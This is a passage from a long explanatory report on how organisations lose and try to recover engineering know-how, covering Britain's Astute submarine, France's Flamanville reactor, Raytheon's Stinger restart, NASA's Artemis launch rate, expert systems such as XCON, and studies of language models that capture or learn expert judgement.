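RAND found the effects of the gap at every stage. Many suppliers had left the business, so parts the designers had hoped to reuse were no longer on sale. Barrow's craftsmen were used to sparse drawings and decided from experience how to build what was shown. The new computer-generated drawings specified the steps, and the two ways of working clashed until both the workforce and the drawings had adapted. The yard had not tested a nuclear submarine for about ten years, or the first of a new class for about 17 years. Soon after the Astute's launch in 2007, an oil pump failed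 and damaged two of its turbine generators.

By August 2002 the Astute programme was more than three years late and several hundred million pounds over budget. The following year the ministry arranged, through the US government, for help from General Dynamics Electric Boat, which designs and builds American submarines. Electric Boat assigned about 100 experienced designers and managers, of whom about a dozen worked at Barrow and the rest sent drawings from the United States over a secure link. The team set up the design software, helped to produce a master plan, and taught the yard's workers to fit out hull sections that were stood on end. One of the team eventually became the Astute project director at Barrow. In 2009 the National Audit Office put the programme £1.35 billion, or 53 per cent, over the original contract price, and the first boat 57 months late.

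Electric Boat could help because it had been designing the American Virginia class, so in effect Britain borrowed another country's practice. This shows that some of the missing knowledge was real and that people could pass it on, though it does not show how much of the overrun the gap had caused. There were several other causes:

- The ministry handed responsibility for the design to GEC-Marconi, which had never designed a submarine, and cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four.
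- The yard changed owners three times in less than five years.
- Both sides expected the new design software to save labour, but it added to costs.
- Construction began when very little of the design was complete.

RAND does not divide the overrun between these causes and the gap. The gap is probably not to blame for all of it, because some of the Vanguard designers still worked at Barrow and GEC-Marconi's team, which was in Farnborough in the south of England, did not bring them in.

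### The price of a design team

Schank, Riposo and colleagues (2005), in *The United Kingdom's Nuclear Submarine Industrial Base*, proposed that Britain avoid another gap in submarine design by keeping a core of about 200 designers, engineers and draughtsmen at work on submarines all the time, at an estimated cost of £15 million a year. Some specialities would need two dozen people and others only a few. When a new design began and the team grew to around 750, the core would teach the newcomers. The people who can lead a whole submarine design are the hardest to replace, because they take 10 to 15 years to develop.

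The study gives no price for rebuilding a lost team, which it says would take several years and "significant funding". As a rough comparison, ten years of the proposed core would cost £150 million, about a ninth of the £1.35 billion Astute overrun. If Britain had been certain to build another class, the core would have paid for itself by preventing more than a ninth of the overrun. If the chance of another class had been one in two, it would have had to prevent more than two-ninths. Both seem plausible, provided the contractor had used the people.

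The United States faced the same decision a few years later, when the Virginia design was ending and the next was years away. In a study for the US Navy, RAND simulated the design workforce at the country's two submarine yards. The researchers compared letting a yard's team shrink to match the remaining work with keeping more people than the yard needed. They counted the cost of severance, hiring and training, and the lower productivity of newcomers. They assumed that design of a new missile submarine would start in 2014 and take 15 years and about 35 million hours.

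*Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* (Schank, Arena and colleagues, 2007) estimates that if Electric Boat let its design team shrink, designing a new submarine would take about three years longer. Keeping about 800 people would avoid the delay and cost 10 per cent less overall. At the other yard, Newport News in Virginia, keeping 1,050 people would save 36 per cent. Both headcounts include people the yards would need for remaining work anyway.

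| | Britain, Barrow and its main suppliers | United States, Electric Boat | United States, Newport News |
|---|---|---|---|
| People to keep | About 200 | About 800 | About 1,050 |
| What the number means | Smallest group that preserves the skills | Cheapest size of team | Cheapest size of team |
| Cost | About £15 million a year | 10% less than shrinking and rebuilding | 36% less than shrinking and rebuilding |
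| Further saving from a 20-year design | Not estimated | 17% | 22% |

The savings from keeping a team together, rather than rebuilding it later, depend on the length of the gap. At Electric Boat they were 0 to 14 per cent if the design started in 2009, but 28 to 31 per cent if it started in 2018. A longer gap makes keeping the team more expensive, but it also leaves fewer people to rebuild from, and in RAND's model the second effect was larger. The savings would eventually shrink, because rebuilding gets no more expensive once the last expert has gone, while the total cost of keeping a team would go on rising every year.

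Both yards supplied the data on hiring and productivity, and both stood to gain if the Navy paid them to keep staff. RAND varied those figures and still found that keeping people was cheaper, but the large difference between two yards doing the same job suggests the exact percentages are not very reliable.

The cheapest option was to start the next design early and spread it over 20 years, so that the team would be doing work the Navy needed. This brings *c* in the formula close to zero, but the design may be out of date by the time the first boat goes to sea.

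Work invented to fill time is a poorer substitute. Schank and Riposo's team considered several kinds for Britain. Updating an existing class mostly gives practice to people who work on electronics and combat systems, and rarely involves the hull or the machinery. Studies of future submarines occupy only 25 to 50 people, who never learn whether a yard could build their designs. Designing underwater drones gives no practice with large or nuclear machinery, or with accommodating a crew. Even all of these together would not keep a full core of designers and engineers in practice. Working on an ally's submarine would be better, but only if the two countries' programmes are out of step. In 2005 they were in step, with Britain and the United States both nearing the end of a design.

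### Bad welds at Flamanville

France tried to keep its nuclear industry in practice by building a reactor, but it started too late. The electricity company EDF did not need more generating capacity in the early 2000s. It decided to build an EPR, a large new type of pressurised water reactor, partly to maintain the industry's skills before EDF had to replace its older plants in the 2020s. It poured the first concrete at Flamanville, on the Normandy coast, in December 2007, and expected to spend €3.3 billion and finish in 54 months.

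In 2019, with the Flamanville reactor still unfinished, EDF's chairman asked Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, to find out what had gone wrong. His report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (Folz, 2019), drew on about seventy interviews and EDF's internal documents. Folz found a general loss of skill, which he thought unsurprising. Construction of the previous French reactors had started between 1984 and 1991, and nobody in Europe had ordered a new one until Finland did in 2003. Specialists had retired, and those who stayed had not used their skills, although maintenance of existing plants had continued.

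Welding was the worst case. Inspectors passed the welds on the brackets that support the reactor building's main crane, but the welds had many defects. Another company had to make new brackets, which delayed the project by more than a year. In 2010 the manufacturer Areva found faults in 80 per cent of the welds that join fittings to the lid of the reactor vessel, and it did not finish the repairs until 2015. EDF announced in 2017 that welds on the main steam pipes did not meet the required quality. It could repair about fifty of them fairly easily, but eight were inside the walls of the containment building. EDF proposed leaving those until after the reactor had started, and in June 2019 the safety regulator refused.

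Folz blamed a shortage of qualified welders and a lack of competence in some of the firms. He found that inspection bodies were so busy with paperwork that they neglected the manual work they were supposed to check. A report by the French parliament's science office, published by the Sénat, also partly blamed lost industrial skills for the faults in the welds.

EDF connected the reactor to the grid in December 2024, about twelve years late. EDF's last cost estimate was €13.2 billion in 2015 prices. In January 2025 France's national audit court, the Cour des comptes, put the total at about €23.7 billion in 2023 prices, including the cost of financing.

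Much of that overrun had causes other than lost knowledge. The original schedule was unrealistic even for an industry in full practice. Chooz B1, the first reactor of the previous French type, took 142 months from first concrete to fuel loading, and the last of that type took 98. EDF began building when it had hardly started the detailed design. It had planned for 5 million hours of engineering and needed more than 20 million. There were eventually about 4,500 design changes, many of which meant redoing finished work. New rules for nuclear pressure equipment took years to settle while factories were already making the parts.

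EDF's own accounts give a rough upper limit on the cost of bad workmanship. The company attributed 35 per cent of the growth in its contracts, from €2.8 billion to about €8.35 billion by 2015, to more material and extra work, 12 per cent to regulation, 15 per cent to delay, and 38 per cent to mishaps and the problems of a first model. Poor welding would fall under the last two categories, which make up just over half of the growth. They also include design changes and ordinary accidents, so workmanship probably accounts for much less. Folz warned that the breakdown was imprecise and sometimes arbitrary. It also predates the dispute over the steam pipes, which raised the share due to welding.

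Management problems are harder to separate from lost skill. EDF chose not to appoint a full-time project director until 2015, but Folz also found that the company had lost some of its ability to run a very large site. People lose that ability without practice, just as welders lose their skill.

When China built two EPRs at Taishan, its companies had been building reactors continuously for about twenty years and had several other sites under way, so they had plenty of qualified welders. The two units took 110 and 113 months to build. The builders also benefited from the earlier work in Finland and France, more space, building two units side by side, and keeping the same managers on site throughout. The skilled workforce evidently helped, but construction still took about twice as long as planned and cost about 60 per cent more than the budget.

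Folz recommended training welders and, above all, a stable long-term programme of new reactors. Some of Flamanville's contractors had thought it was not worth hiring and investing because they expected no further orders. A single project therefore does little to restore an industry's skills, because suppliers train people only if they expect to need them again.

### Raytheon's recalled retirees

An organisation that has let its production line run down can still bring back its former workers. Raytheon did this for the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. The US military had not bought any for almost twenty years when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The United States then sent Ukraine large numbers from its stocks and ordered replacements.

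In June 2023 Wes Kremer, Raytheon's president, told Defense One that the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the missile. Workers took old test equipment out of warehouses and followed Carter-era drawings. They still fitted some parts by hand, because Raytheon would have had to qualify a redesigned version.

This was a favourable case because the line had never closed completely. Raytheon had been making a small number of Stingers for a foreign customer. The timing also helped, since a technician who was 50 when American orders stopped was about 70 when the company called. Ten years later, it might have found hardly anyone. The account comes from Kremer, an executive speaking to a reporter, and gives no figures for how much time the retirees saved. They could not solve every problem, because manufacturers no longer made some of the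 electronic parts. Raytheon did not expect to deliver the missiles ordered in May 2022 until 2026.

The case also shows a weakness in the formula at the start of this section, which counts only money. An army that runs short of missiles in a war may be unable to wait four years for more, however much it can spend. That strengthens the argument for keeping a production line running slowly without a break, or for keeping a list of retired staff and paying a few of them to train people every year.

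### Flying the Moon rocket more often

NASA argues for keeping people in practice at launching rockets as well as building them. In February 2026 engineers preparing the Artemis II Moon flight found hydrogen leaking from the SLS rocket, and later that month the flow of helium in its upper stage stopped. Both faults resembled problems before Artemis I in 2022. The Space Review's *Accelerating Artemis* (2026) reports that Isaacman, NASA's administrator, blamed the gap of more than three years between launches. According to CBS News' *NASA announces major overhaul of Artemis moon program amid safety concerns, delays*, he said that skills do not atrophy when people use them.

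On 27 February Isaacman announced that NASA would aim to launch an SLS every ten months. Artemis III, which was to have landed astronauts on the Moon, would instead fly in 2027 and practise meeting and possibly docking with one or both commercial lunar landers in Earth orbit. Two landing missions would follow in 2028. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Makes a "Course Correction" for the Artemis Program* (2026), Isaacman said that the old launch rate was too low to maintain the launch teams' skills and "muscle memory". Wayne Hale, a former space shuttle programme manager, agreed that launch and mission control teams needed regular flights to stay in practice.

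NASA also decided to stop changing the rocket. It cancelled a more powerful upper stage, new boosters, and a second launch tower that was about 90 per cent complete and had cost more than $1 billion, according to NASASpaceflight (2026). Isaacman said he did not want every SLS to be "a work of art". The first landing mission will still need a different upper stage, because the rocket that supplied the current one is out of production and no stages will be left after Artemis III. It will use the Centaur V, which its manufacturer already makes for another rocket.

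The repeated faults are weak evidence that NASA's teams had forgotten anything. A seal that leaks in 2022 and again in 2026 may be a poor seal, and a practised crew would only have replaced it sooner. Workers did replace the hydrogen seals, and the next fuelling test showed no significant leak. The general argument that crews lose experience between flights is stronger. If launch crews lost experience at the rate Benkard found at Lockheed, they would keep about two-thirds of it over ten months and about a fifth over the 40 months between the first two flights. Launch crews do different work from aircraft workers, and some of them practise on other rockets, but the difference is large enough to matter even if the true rate is much lower. Ten months is still slow compared with the 1960s, when, according to Isaacman, NASA launched about once every three months.

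Flying more often keeps a team in practice only if its members stay. Contractors make up 75 per cent of NASA's workforce, Isaacman said, according to WTOP's *NASA adds another moon mission to Artemis program*. Aerospace America's *Isaacman Expects More Rocket Launches, More Commercial Collaboration, and No Distractions* (2026) gives a similar share, with about 14,500 agency staff and more than 40,000 contractors.

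In July 2025 NASA said that about 3,870 employees had applied to leave under the government's voluntary resignation scheme. It expected its staff to fall from about 18,000 to about 14,000, including normal departures. Volunteers for such schemes are often close to retirement, and newcomers would have learned from them.

In a May letter to staff, *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) ruled out layoffs and set out ways to rebuild. NASA would offer civil service jobs to some contractors who had worked only for the agency for years, especially in launch, operations and critical engineering. A scheme called NASA Force would bring in people from industry and universities for fixed terms, partly to mentor younger staff. Hiring a contractor who already works on the rocket adds no skill, since the same person does the same job, but it makes NASA less likely to lose that skill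 when a contract ends. It also gives NASA more people who can judge a supplier's work. Britain's ministry lacked such people when it cut its staff at Barrow.

In January 2026 NASA joined four of the five main sections of the core stage for Artemis III, and by March it had awarded a contract for the new upper stage. Artemis II flew in April. As of December 2026 the plan has not shortened any gap between launches, because the next SLS is not due to fly until 2027. If Artemis III launches in the middle of that year, the gap will be about 14 months, which is much shorter than the 40 months before Artemis II but longer than the ten-month goal.

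The plan may preserve the wrong skill. SLS burns liquid hydrogen in engines designed for the space shuttle in the 1970s, and Isaacman's letter says that NASA will eventually move its Moon missions to commercial vehicles. By then, technicians may have spent years getting better at assembling a rocket that will not fly again. At Lockheed only about 70 per cent of experience carried over between two versions of the same airliner, and less would presumably carry over between two unrelated rockets. Standardising the rocket also ends the work of designing its successors. NASA will have people who can build and launch an SLS, but fewer who have recently taken a large rocket stage from first drawing to first flight. Britain had the same trouble with the Astute, whose designers had gone too long without a new submarine to design.

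The objection applies more to the factory than to operations, because mission controllers, recovery crews and the engineers who decide whether a spacecraft is safe to fly will need most of the same skills whatever rocket carries it. Artemis III will also give them practice at docking Orion with a lander, which has not yet been done. Changing little hardware between flights also gives engineers a better chance of noticing which change caused a fault, as they failed to do with Orion's heat shield before Artemis I.

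NASA could answer much of the objection by having a small team design and test a real stage or engine while the SLS keeps flying, at a scale it could afford to continue. It could also check whether frequent flying works. If the teams lacked practice, the hours needed to stack and test each rocket and the number of mistakes inspectors find should fall between Artemis III and Artemis V. If the leaks come back while those numbers improve, the seals need a new design.

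## Software built to hold an expert's knowledge

In the mid-1980s Aldo Cimino, one of the Campbell Soup Company's experts on cooking canned food, was retiring after forty-four years. According to Oravec's *Canning Knowledge*, the company reportedly had a computer program designed to replace him. It could instead have trained apprentices to keep his skills in use.

Expert systems were programs that applied if-then rules drawn from interviews with an expert. They appealed to managers who did not want to pay for a team in quiet years. Managers could copy a program to every factory and still have it after the expert had left. Language models have since revived the hope of keeping expertise in software, using documents, recordings and records of past work instead of hand-written rules.

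### Rules from two men near retirement

Campbell sterilises food in the can, so a faulty cooker can spoil a whole run. With help from Texas Instruments, the company built the Cooker Advisor to diagnose faults in these machines, according to the text of a mid-1980s exhibition, Computer History Museum's *Expert Systems*. One of its rules, put into plainer English, runs:

- IF the cooker has a temperature fault,
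- AND the fault is at the intermediate cooling spray,
- AND the air signals going into and out of the spray's controller are correct,
- AND the spray's valve is not open,
- THEN the valve is not working properly, so check its instruments and air signal.

Oravec says instead that the program was meant to work out how long to cook the products. The rule supports the museum's account, since it deals with a stuck valve rather than cooking times.

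The program reasoned backwards from a possible fault, such as a bad valve. It found the rules that would establish the fault and looked for the facts those rules needed. This method needed relatively few rules and was common in software that sold for less than $1,000.

General Electric (GE) built a larger system around the knowledge of David Smith, a senior field service engineer for its diesel-electric locomotives who was also close to retirement. Piero Bonissone and Harold Johnson, of the company's research centre, described it at a 1983 workshop whose proceedings are Denver Research Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*. A railway repair shop usually starts with only the symptoms the train crew reported, and an inexperienced mechanic can waste a lot of time on tests. With GE's program, the mechanic answered a fixed set of questions. The program looked up the locomotive's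 past failures and the usual weaknesses of its model, listed likely faults, and then tried to prove or disprove each one.

One rule diagnosed a fuel system fault if the engine was idling, the fuel pressure was below 38 pounds per square inch, the mechanic had read the pressure from the locomotive's own gauge, and he knew that the gauge was accurate. Another rule gave the method for checking the gauge, which was to attach a good test gauge and compare the readings. An experienced repairer may distrust a gauge without thinking to mention it, and a manual may leave out the check. By making the check a rule, the developers recorded it in a form that a beginner could use.

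GE's locomotive business received the first field version in July 1983. It had about 530 rules, of which 330 diagnosed faults and suggested repairs and 200 ran a help system with drawings and film clips. Bonissone and Johnson wrote that the rules covered only part of the engineer's knowledge, and planned to expand them to about 1,200 after six months of trials. They called the early results promising but did not count how many diagnoses were correct.

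By 1999 GE's researchers were using another method, which *ICARUS* (Varma, 1999) describes. Locomotives by then produced so many automatic fault messages that people had trouble interpreting them. The new system compared the messages with a library of past cases, which the researchers built from repair records and checked with experts. GE still needed its experts, but it no longer relied only on what they could say.

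### Getting the rules out, and keeping them right

Developers usually extracted rules by going through real cases with the expert. For PUFF, a program from the 1970s that interpreted breathing tests, they chose a hundred patients who covered the range of lung diseases, and ended up with 55 rules. They tried the rules on more patients as they went. The specialist was sometimes surprised that a wrong diagnosis could follow logically from the rules agreed so far.

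Those surprises were useful because a computer follows rules literally, so a missing step produces a wrong answer while the expert is still there to supply the step. Sending a build file to strangers before a factory closes works the same way. Both tests find only the gaps that the chosen examples expose.

Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, compared the high expectations of the time with the results of real projects. They found that each system suited a single task and often did not show where its knowledge ended. A mechanic working on an unfamiliar engine knows that he is guessing, but GE's program could have applied its 38-pound rule to any engine that matched the four conditions, including one designed to idle at a lower pressure.

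The history of XCON, the best-known expert system, shows what such a program costs to maintain, although it did not replace anyone who was retiring. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers as sets of components, and somebody had to work out how the parts in each order would fit together. DEC had tried and failed to automate this with ordinary software. In *R1*, McDermott (1980) describes the program he wrote for the job, which took a customer's order and produced diagrams of the assembled machine. DEC later renamed it XCON. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy and was saving the company an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*.

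Keeping XCON correct was much harder. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that it had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 rules a week. XCON still performed well, but its staff found it increasingly difficult to change, so DEC developed a new programming language for rewriting it.

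XCON was hard to maintain because its rules affected one another. A new rule could produce a fact that triggered an old one, or apply in a case that another rule already handled. The 6,200 rules formed about 19 million pairs. Most never interacted, but anyone changing a rule had to know which ones did. The people who maintained XCON carried that knowledge in their heads, as Naur would have predicted. The company therefore needed a second group of experts to look after the program, in addition to those whose knowledge it held.

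The rules would be easier to keep up to date after a programme has stopped, because nobody is redesigning the product. A rule about how two parts of an old rocket engine fit together will stay true. But rules about how to make or repair things go out of date when the equipment changes, and a restarted factory rarely has its original equipment. Campbell's valve rule, for example, would be useless on a cooker whose valve did not run on air.

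*Expert Systems and Knowledge-Based Engineering (1984-1991)* (Oravec, 2014), an article on Campbell's system, discusses the accusations of hype and the failures that followed the early enthusiasm. Oravec criticises the approach for treating expertise as the property of one person, when much of it belongs to people who work together. This criticism is fair for knowledge that Collins called collective, such as how much variation a trade will accept. It matters less for a faulty valve, where one experienced person may well know most of what there is to know.

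### Asking a store of documents

A language model can work from ordinary text, so nobody has to turn an expert's words into rules. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds passages in a chosen set of documents, and the model uses them to answer a question. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, March 2026) proposes such a system for the energy industry, where many experienced engineers are approaching retirement.

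Suppose an engineer who has run a refinery's pumps for thirty years is about to leave. Interviewers would record him on video in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes, asking him to explain his decisions in particular situations. They would also film him thinking aloud while he dealt with a real or simulated problem. The store would also hold his reports, emails and annotated procedures, after software had removed personal details.

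Speech-recognition software would transcribe the recordings. A language model would then pick out four types of statement: facts, rules for making decisions, signs that something is wrong, and good practice. One statement might be that the engineer ignores a certain vibration during the first ten minutes after a cold start. The system would give each statement a confidence score based on how many sources supported it, and the engineer would check the statement before it was stored.

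Another program would convert each approved statement into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system would save the embedding with the statement's source, date, type and confidence score.

Two years later, a new engineer might ask why a pump shakes in the morning. The system would convert her question into numbers too, find the stored statements closest to it, and pass them to a language model, which would write an answer and cite the statements it used. She would not need to know that her predecessor called the shaking "vibration". This deals with one weakness of NASA's lessons-learned database, in which engineers had to guess the words someone else had used, but she would still have to suspect a problem before she asked.

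Cervera did not test any of this. The paper describes a design and a plan for a pilot with 5 to 10 people. Its targets include accuracy above 85 per cent, training new staff in 20 per cent less time, and saving 15 per cent of the time senior engineers spend answering questions. The abstract's claim that the system can greatly speed up knowledge transfer is therefore a prediction. Even if the pilot met its accuracy target, up to one answer in seven could be wrong. A newcomer could check some answers against the cited source, but would have trouble spotting an error that the expert had approved.

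In the plan's main test, the expert would mark a sample of the system's answers for accuracy. This is a good way to check whether the software has distorted what he said, but it would not reveal anything he left out or never knew. The people who first made Fogbank, for example, would have approved a description of the process that did not mention the impurity, because they did not know it mattered.

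Such a store should be easier to maintain than XCON, because adding a document does not stop another one from working. But outdated statements stay until somebody removes them, and a search may return an old instruction alongside the one that replaced it. The date on each statement helps only if the reader notices it. The design also lets experts demand the deletion of everything they contributed, in line with European data protection law. That is reasonable for the expert, but an organisation that relied on the store could lose some of its knowledge a second time. Cervera suggests a licence agreement, signed before the interviews, to settle who owns the material.

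### Sending a program round the office

Expert Mind starts with a known expert, but in a large organisation nobody may be sure who knows what. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (July 2025), Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues tested a language model that had to find out by asking. The model's task was to describe a data table, including what each column meant. It questioned one employee, updated its description, scored the result, and then decided whether to ask another question or move on to someone the employee had mentioned.

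The employees were language models too. The researchers invented companies of 20, 75 or 200 people, with different numbers of management layers and informal contacts. In each company, one person began with all the facts about the table. The facts then spread between colleagues as a disease does, and each person became less likely to pass them on over time. Every employee received a written description of what they knew. The researchers ran 288 combinations of settings three times each, for a total of 864 simulations.

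The reported 94.9 per cent "full-knowledge recall" means that in 820 of the 864 runs, the final description mentioned every column of the table. The model already knew the table's name and columns when it started, so this shows little about what it had learned from anyone. A second model compared the descriptions of the columns with the originals and gave them 4.4 out of 5 for faithfulness but only 2.7 for coherence. The interviewing model gave its own final descriptions an average of 7.4 out of 10, and lowered this to 6.7 when it could see the correct answer.

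The model reached the person who knew everything in roughly three runs out of ten, but the quality of its description had almost nothing to do with whether it did. It could assemble the facts from people who each knew a few. In a company of 200, this took about 36 conversations on average, which a program would have time for but a human interviewer might not.

But the result depends on the assumption that the one expert had already been talking to colleagues. Organisations losing staff to retirement often worry about the opposite case, in which one person knows why a part needs a particular rinse and has never told anybody. Despite the paper's title, the simulation also contained no tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because every fact existed as text before the employees were asked for it. Zuin and colleagues have begun using the program with real staff at their company, Kunumi, and say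 that early results show better documentation. For now, the study is fair evidence that a model can collect scattered details that people are able and willing to state.

### Learning from what experts do

If experts cannot describe their skill, software might learn it by studying their work. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They used real online conversations with children aged about six to eleven, each ending with a pupil's mistake. For each mistake, they had a novice tutor's actual reply and the reply an expert said they would have given.

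The researchers gave 320 of these conversations to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and told it to work out how the experts were thinking. It wrote a guide with eight steps, such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking questions that lead towards the answer, and getting the pupil to try again. They compared it with a guide that earlier researchers had based on interviews with four expert tutors. Its three steps were to identify the type of error, choose a strategy and decide on the strategy's purpose, with a menu of options at each step.

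In the first experiment, GPT-4o replied to 122 new mistakes using either one of the guides or no guide. The researchers then had GPT-4o score every reply from 0 to 10 for how useful, caring and human it sounded. Replies written with the guide learned from conversations averaged a quarter of a point higher than those written with the interview guide, and two-thirds of a point higher than the experts' own replies.

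The second experiment was closer to the problem of training a successor. The researchers recruited 500 people online who had never tutored mathematics and asked each to reply to five mistakes. They dropped those who ignored the instructions or failed an attention check, leaving 456. The table shows how far their scores fell short of the experts' scores for the same mistakes.

| Guide the novices received | Average gap behind the experts, in points out of 10 |
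|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o's guide, written without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
| Guide from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's guide, learned from 320 conversations | −0.09 |

Judging by their scores, the novices who used the last guide did about as well as the experts. Each group's gap from the experts is uncertain by about 0.7 points either way, but the difference between the last guide and the interview guide is too large to be chance.

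It is less clear that the novices had acquired the experts' knowledge. The learned guide outscored the interview guide mainly on caring. On usefulness, the difference was small enough to be chance in both experiments. About 60 per cent of the replies from novices with the learned guide opened with a phrase such as "Great job" or "Good try", but opening with praise is easy and widely known advice. Cho and colleagues also tried general tutoring tips from a college website, and replies written with those scored as well overall as replies written with the learned guide. The learned guide beat the tips on usefulness by 0.4 to 0.6 points, which is the best sign that the conversations had taught the model something about teaching mathematics.

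The scores have limits. Eight experienced tutors marked a sample of the replies, and their ranking agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's overall (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on usefulness (0.54). Nobody measured whether children learned anything. A model may prefer its own replies to an expert's because they are better, or because the scoring rewards something the expert had good reason to ignore. The interview guide was also a fairly weak comparison, since a menu of options helps a beginner less than a list of instructions does.

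Several checks support the study's findings. Two newer models from Anthropic produced much the same pattern when they did the whole task, including the scoring. An older, weaker one did not, and the experts' guide beat all of its guides, so the method depends on having a capable model. When GPT-4o had only one to three conversations to learn from, its guide produced replies that scored no better than the experts' own. Scores rose with more examples and then levelled off.

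Tutoring by text suits this method unusually well because the text records everything the tutor does. A film of a welder would show her movements but not the sound she was listening for. Some engineering judgement is recorded in writing, though. Livermore's designers ruled on so many blemished parts that two months of reports on one weapon system would match the number of examples that GPT-4o had. Change orders and rejection slips record the same kind of decision. NASA listed its Saturn change orders for destruction in 1991, when nobody could have learned much from thousands of them at once. An archivist today would have a better reason to keep them, because software might be able to learn from them.

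### Whether a model can learn judgement

A model that copies past rulings will copy their mistakes too. To do better, it needs to learn which rulings turned out to be right. Two tests published in 2026 suggest how much this matters, although both concern AI research, not engineering.

In October 2026 Jaffe and Sherburn published *TasteVal*, which measures how well a model chooses experiments. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions for eight open-ended problems in AI research. The same coding agent ran the experiments every time, so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, and Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each one. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

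Two months earlier Baig, Joren and Benton had published *TASTE*, a test in which a model reads two proposals for AI safety research and picks the better one. Experts had labelled 92 such pairs. The best model agreed with their labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for humans. In November Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two of them scored near chance (50 per cent), and according to the title of her article, GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

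With 92 pairs, tossing a coin would score 60 per cent or more about one time in 25. The August score is therefore weak evidence that any model had this ability, and the lower scores in November may not reflect a decline in ability. The safer conclusion is that the models showed little sign of sharing the experts' judgement, even as newer ones became much better at choosing experiments.

The most likely explanation is the difference in feedback. In *TasteVal* the model ran an experiment, saw the result and could change its approach, and the final score depended on how well the method worked. In *TASTE* it had to predict an opinion with no result to correct it, and the experts did not always agree with one another. Developers can also train a model on thousands of tasks that a computer can mark, but they have far fewer reliable labels for which proposal is wiser. Other differences between the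 tests could account for some of the gap, since they used different models and set different tasks.

Only some judgements in an engineering programme are tested against results. GE's mechanics found out the same day whether a new fuel filter had cured the engine. A model could learn a good deal from records like theirs, because each diagnosis comes with its outcome. A designer who accepted a scratched part for a weapon that nobody would ever fire never found out whether the decision was right. A model trained on those rulings would at best learn what the designers tended to say, and nobody could tell from the files when they were wrong.

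### Answers that confirm themselves

A language model can propose an explanation for a lost technique in seconds, so its usefulness now depends largely on how hard the explanation is to check. Proposed solutions to old ciphers take almost no effort to check, and AFP reported in October 2026, in *'Mixed feelings'*, that people using ordinary AI models had solved dozens of these ciphers that autumn. Carter Church, an engineer, used GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps a list of unsolved ciphers online, said that AI had helped to crack most of the list since mid-September.

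The people who devised these ciphers left no notes and have been dead for centuries, so solving the ciphers recovered lost knowledge. This worked because a solver can recognise a correct solution without asking anyone. A simple cipher that swaps each letter of the alphabet for another has about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys, but hardly any strings of letters make sense as language, so each letter of the message rules out roughly eight in nine of the remaining wrong keys. After about 28 letters, only one key is likely to give readable English, and a solver who can read a whole page with one key can be practically certain it is right. More complicated ciphers need longer messages, and a very short message may never have a certain solution.

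Old software is nearly as easy to check. Suppose a payroll program pays some workers a few pence less than the written rules require. A model might read the code and suggest that the program rounds down for anyone hired before 1987. A programmer can test that in minutes by running the program on two invented workers who differ only in the year they were hired. If she rewrites the program, she can run both versions on the same thousands of past records and compare the results. She needs a computer that can run the old version, and the lack of one was one of the obstacles for the team that recovered the IMAGE satellite.

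These tests establish what the program does, but the code may not show why. The rounding might be a mistake, or it might implement a forgotten union agreement. The model can often produce a plausible reason, but running the program cannot confirm it. Naur thought the reasons were the part that was lost with the team. A letter from the union in the company's files would settle the question, which is another reason to keep the files where a model can search them.

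A missing step in a physical process is much more expensive to check. Someone has to make the thing and test it.

| What a model might propose | How to check it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The key to an old cipher | Decode the rest of the message | Very little, unless the message is short |
| What an old program does | Run it on chosen inputs | Inputs that nobody tried; the reason for the behaviour |
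| The fault in a locomotive | Replace the part and run the engine | A second fault that the repair has hidden |
| A missing step in making a material | Make a batch and test it | Changes that appear only as the material ages |
| How to make a difficult weld | Weld samples, then X-ray them and cut them open | Whether other welders can repeat it |
| Whether a blemish is harmless | Test a blemished part to failure, if that is possible | The conditions that the test left out |

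A model can still save time by suggesting what to test first. Suppose a restarted production line differs from the old one in 40 recorded ways, one of which is spoiling the product, and each trial batch takes two weeks. Engineers who restored the old steps one at a time would need about 20 trials on average, or 40 weeks. If a model could reliably place the cause among its first five suggestions, they would need at most ten weeks.

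They could do almost as well without a model by restoring half of the old steps at once, seeing whether the batch improved, and then halving the remaining list again. That takes six trials, or 12 weeks. It fails if the steps depend on one another or if the factory can no longer carry out some of the old ones, and in those cases a good guess is more useful. Neither method works if the difference that matters is not on the list. At Oak Ridge, the list would have included the new cleaning method, which was a known change, but it might have missed a substance that came from the old building's pipes.

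Before trusting a model with decisions that are expensive to check, an organisation can test it on past cases whose outcomes it knows, such as castings that inspectors passed and that later cracked. It has to keep these cases out of the store and take them from files the model never saw in training. It also needs enough of them for the score to mean more than it did with 92 pairs. Somebody still has to make the trial weld, cut it open and decide whether it is sound, which takes some of the same skill that the software was supposed to preserve.

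## What automation does to the people who would check it

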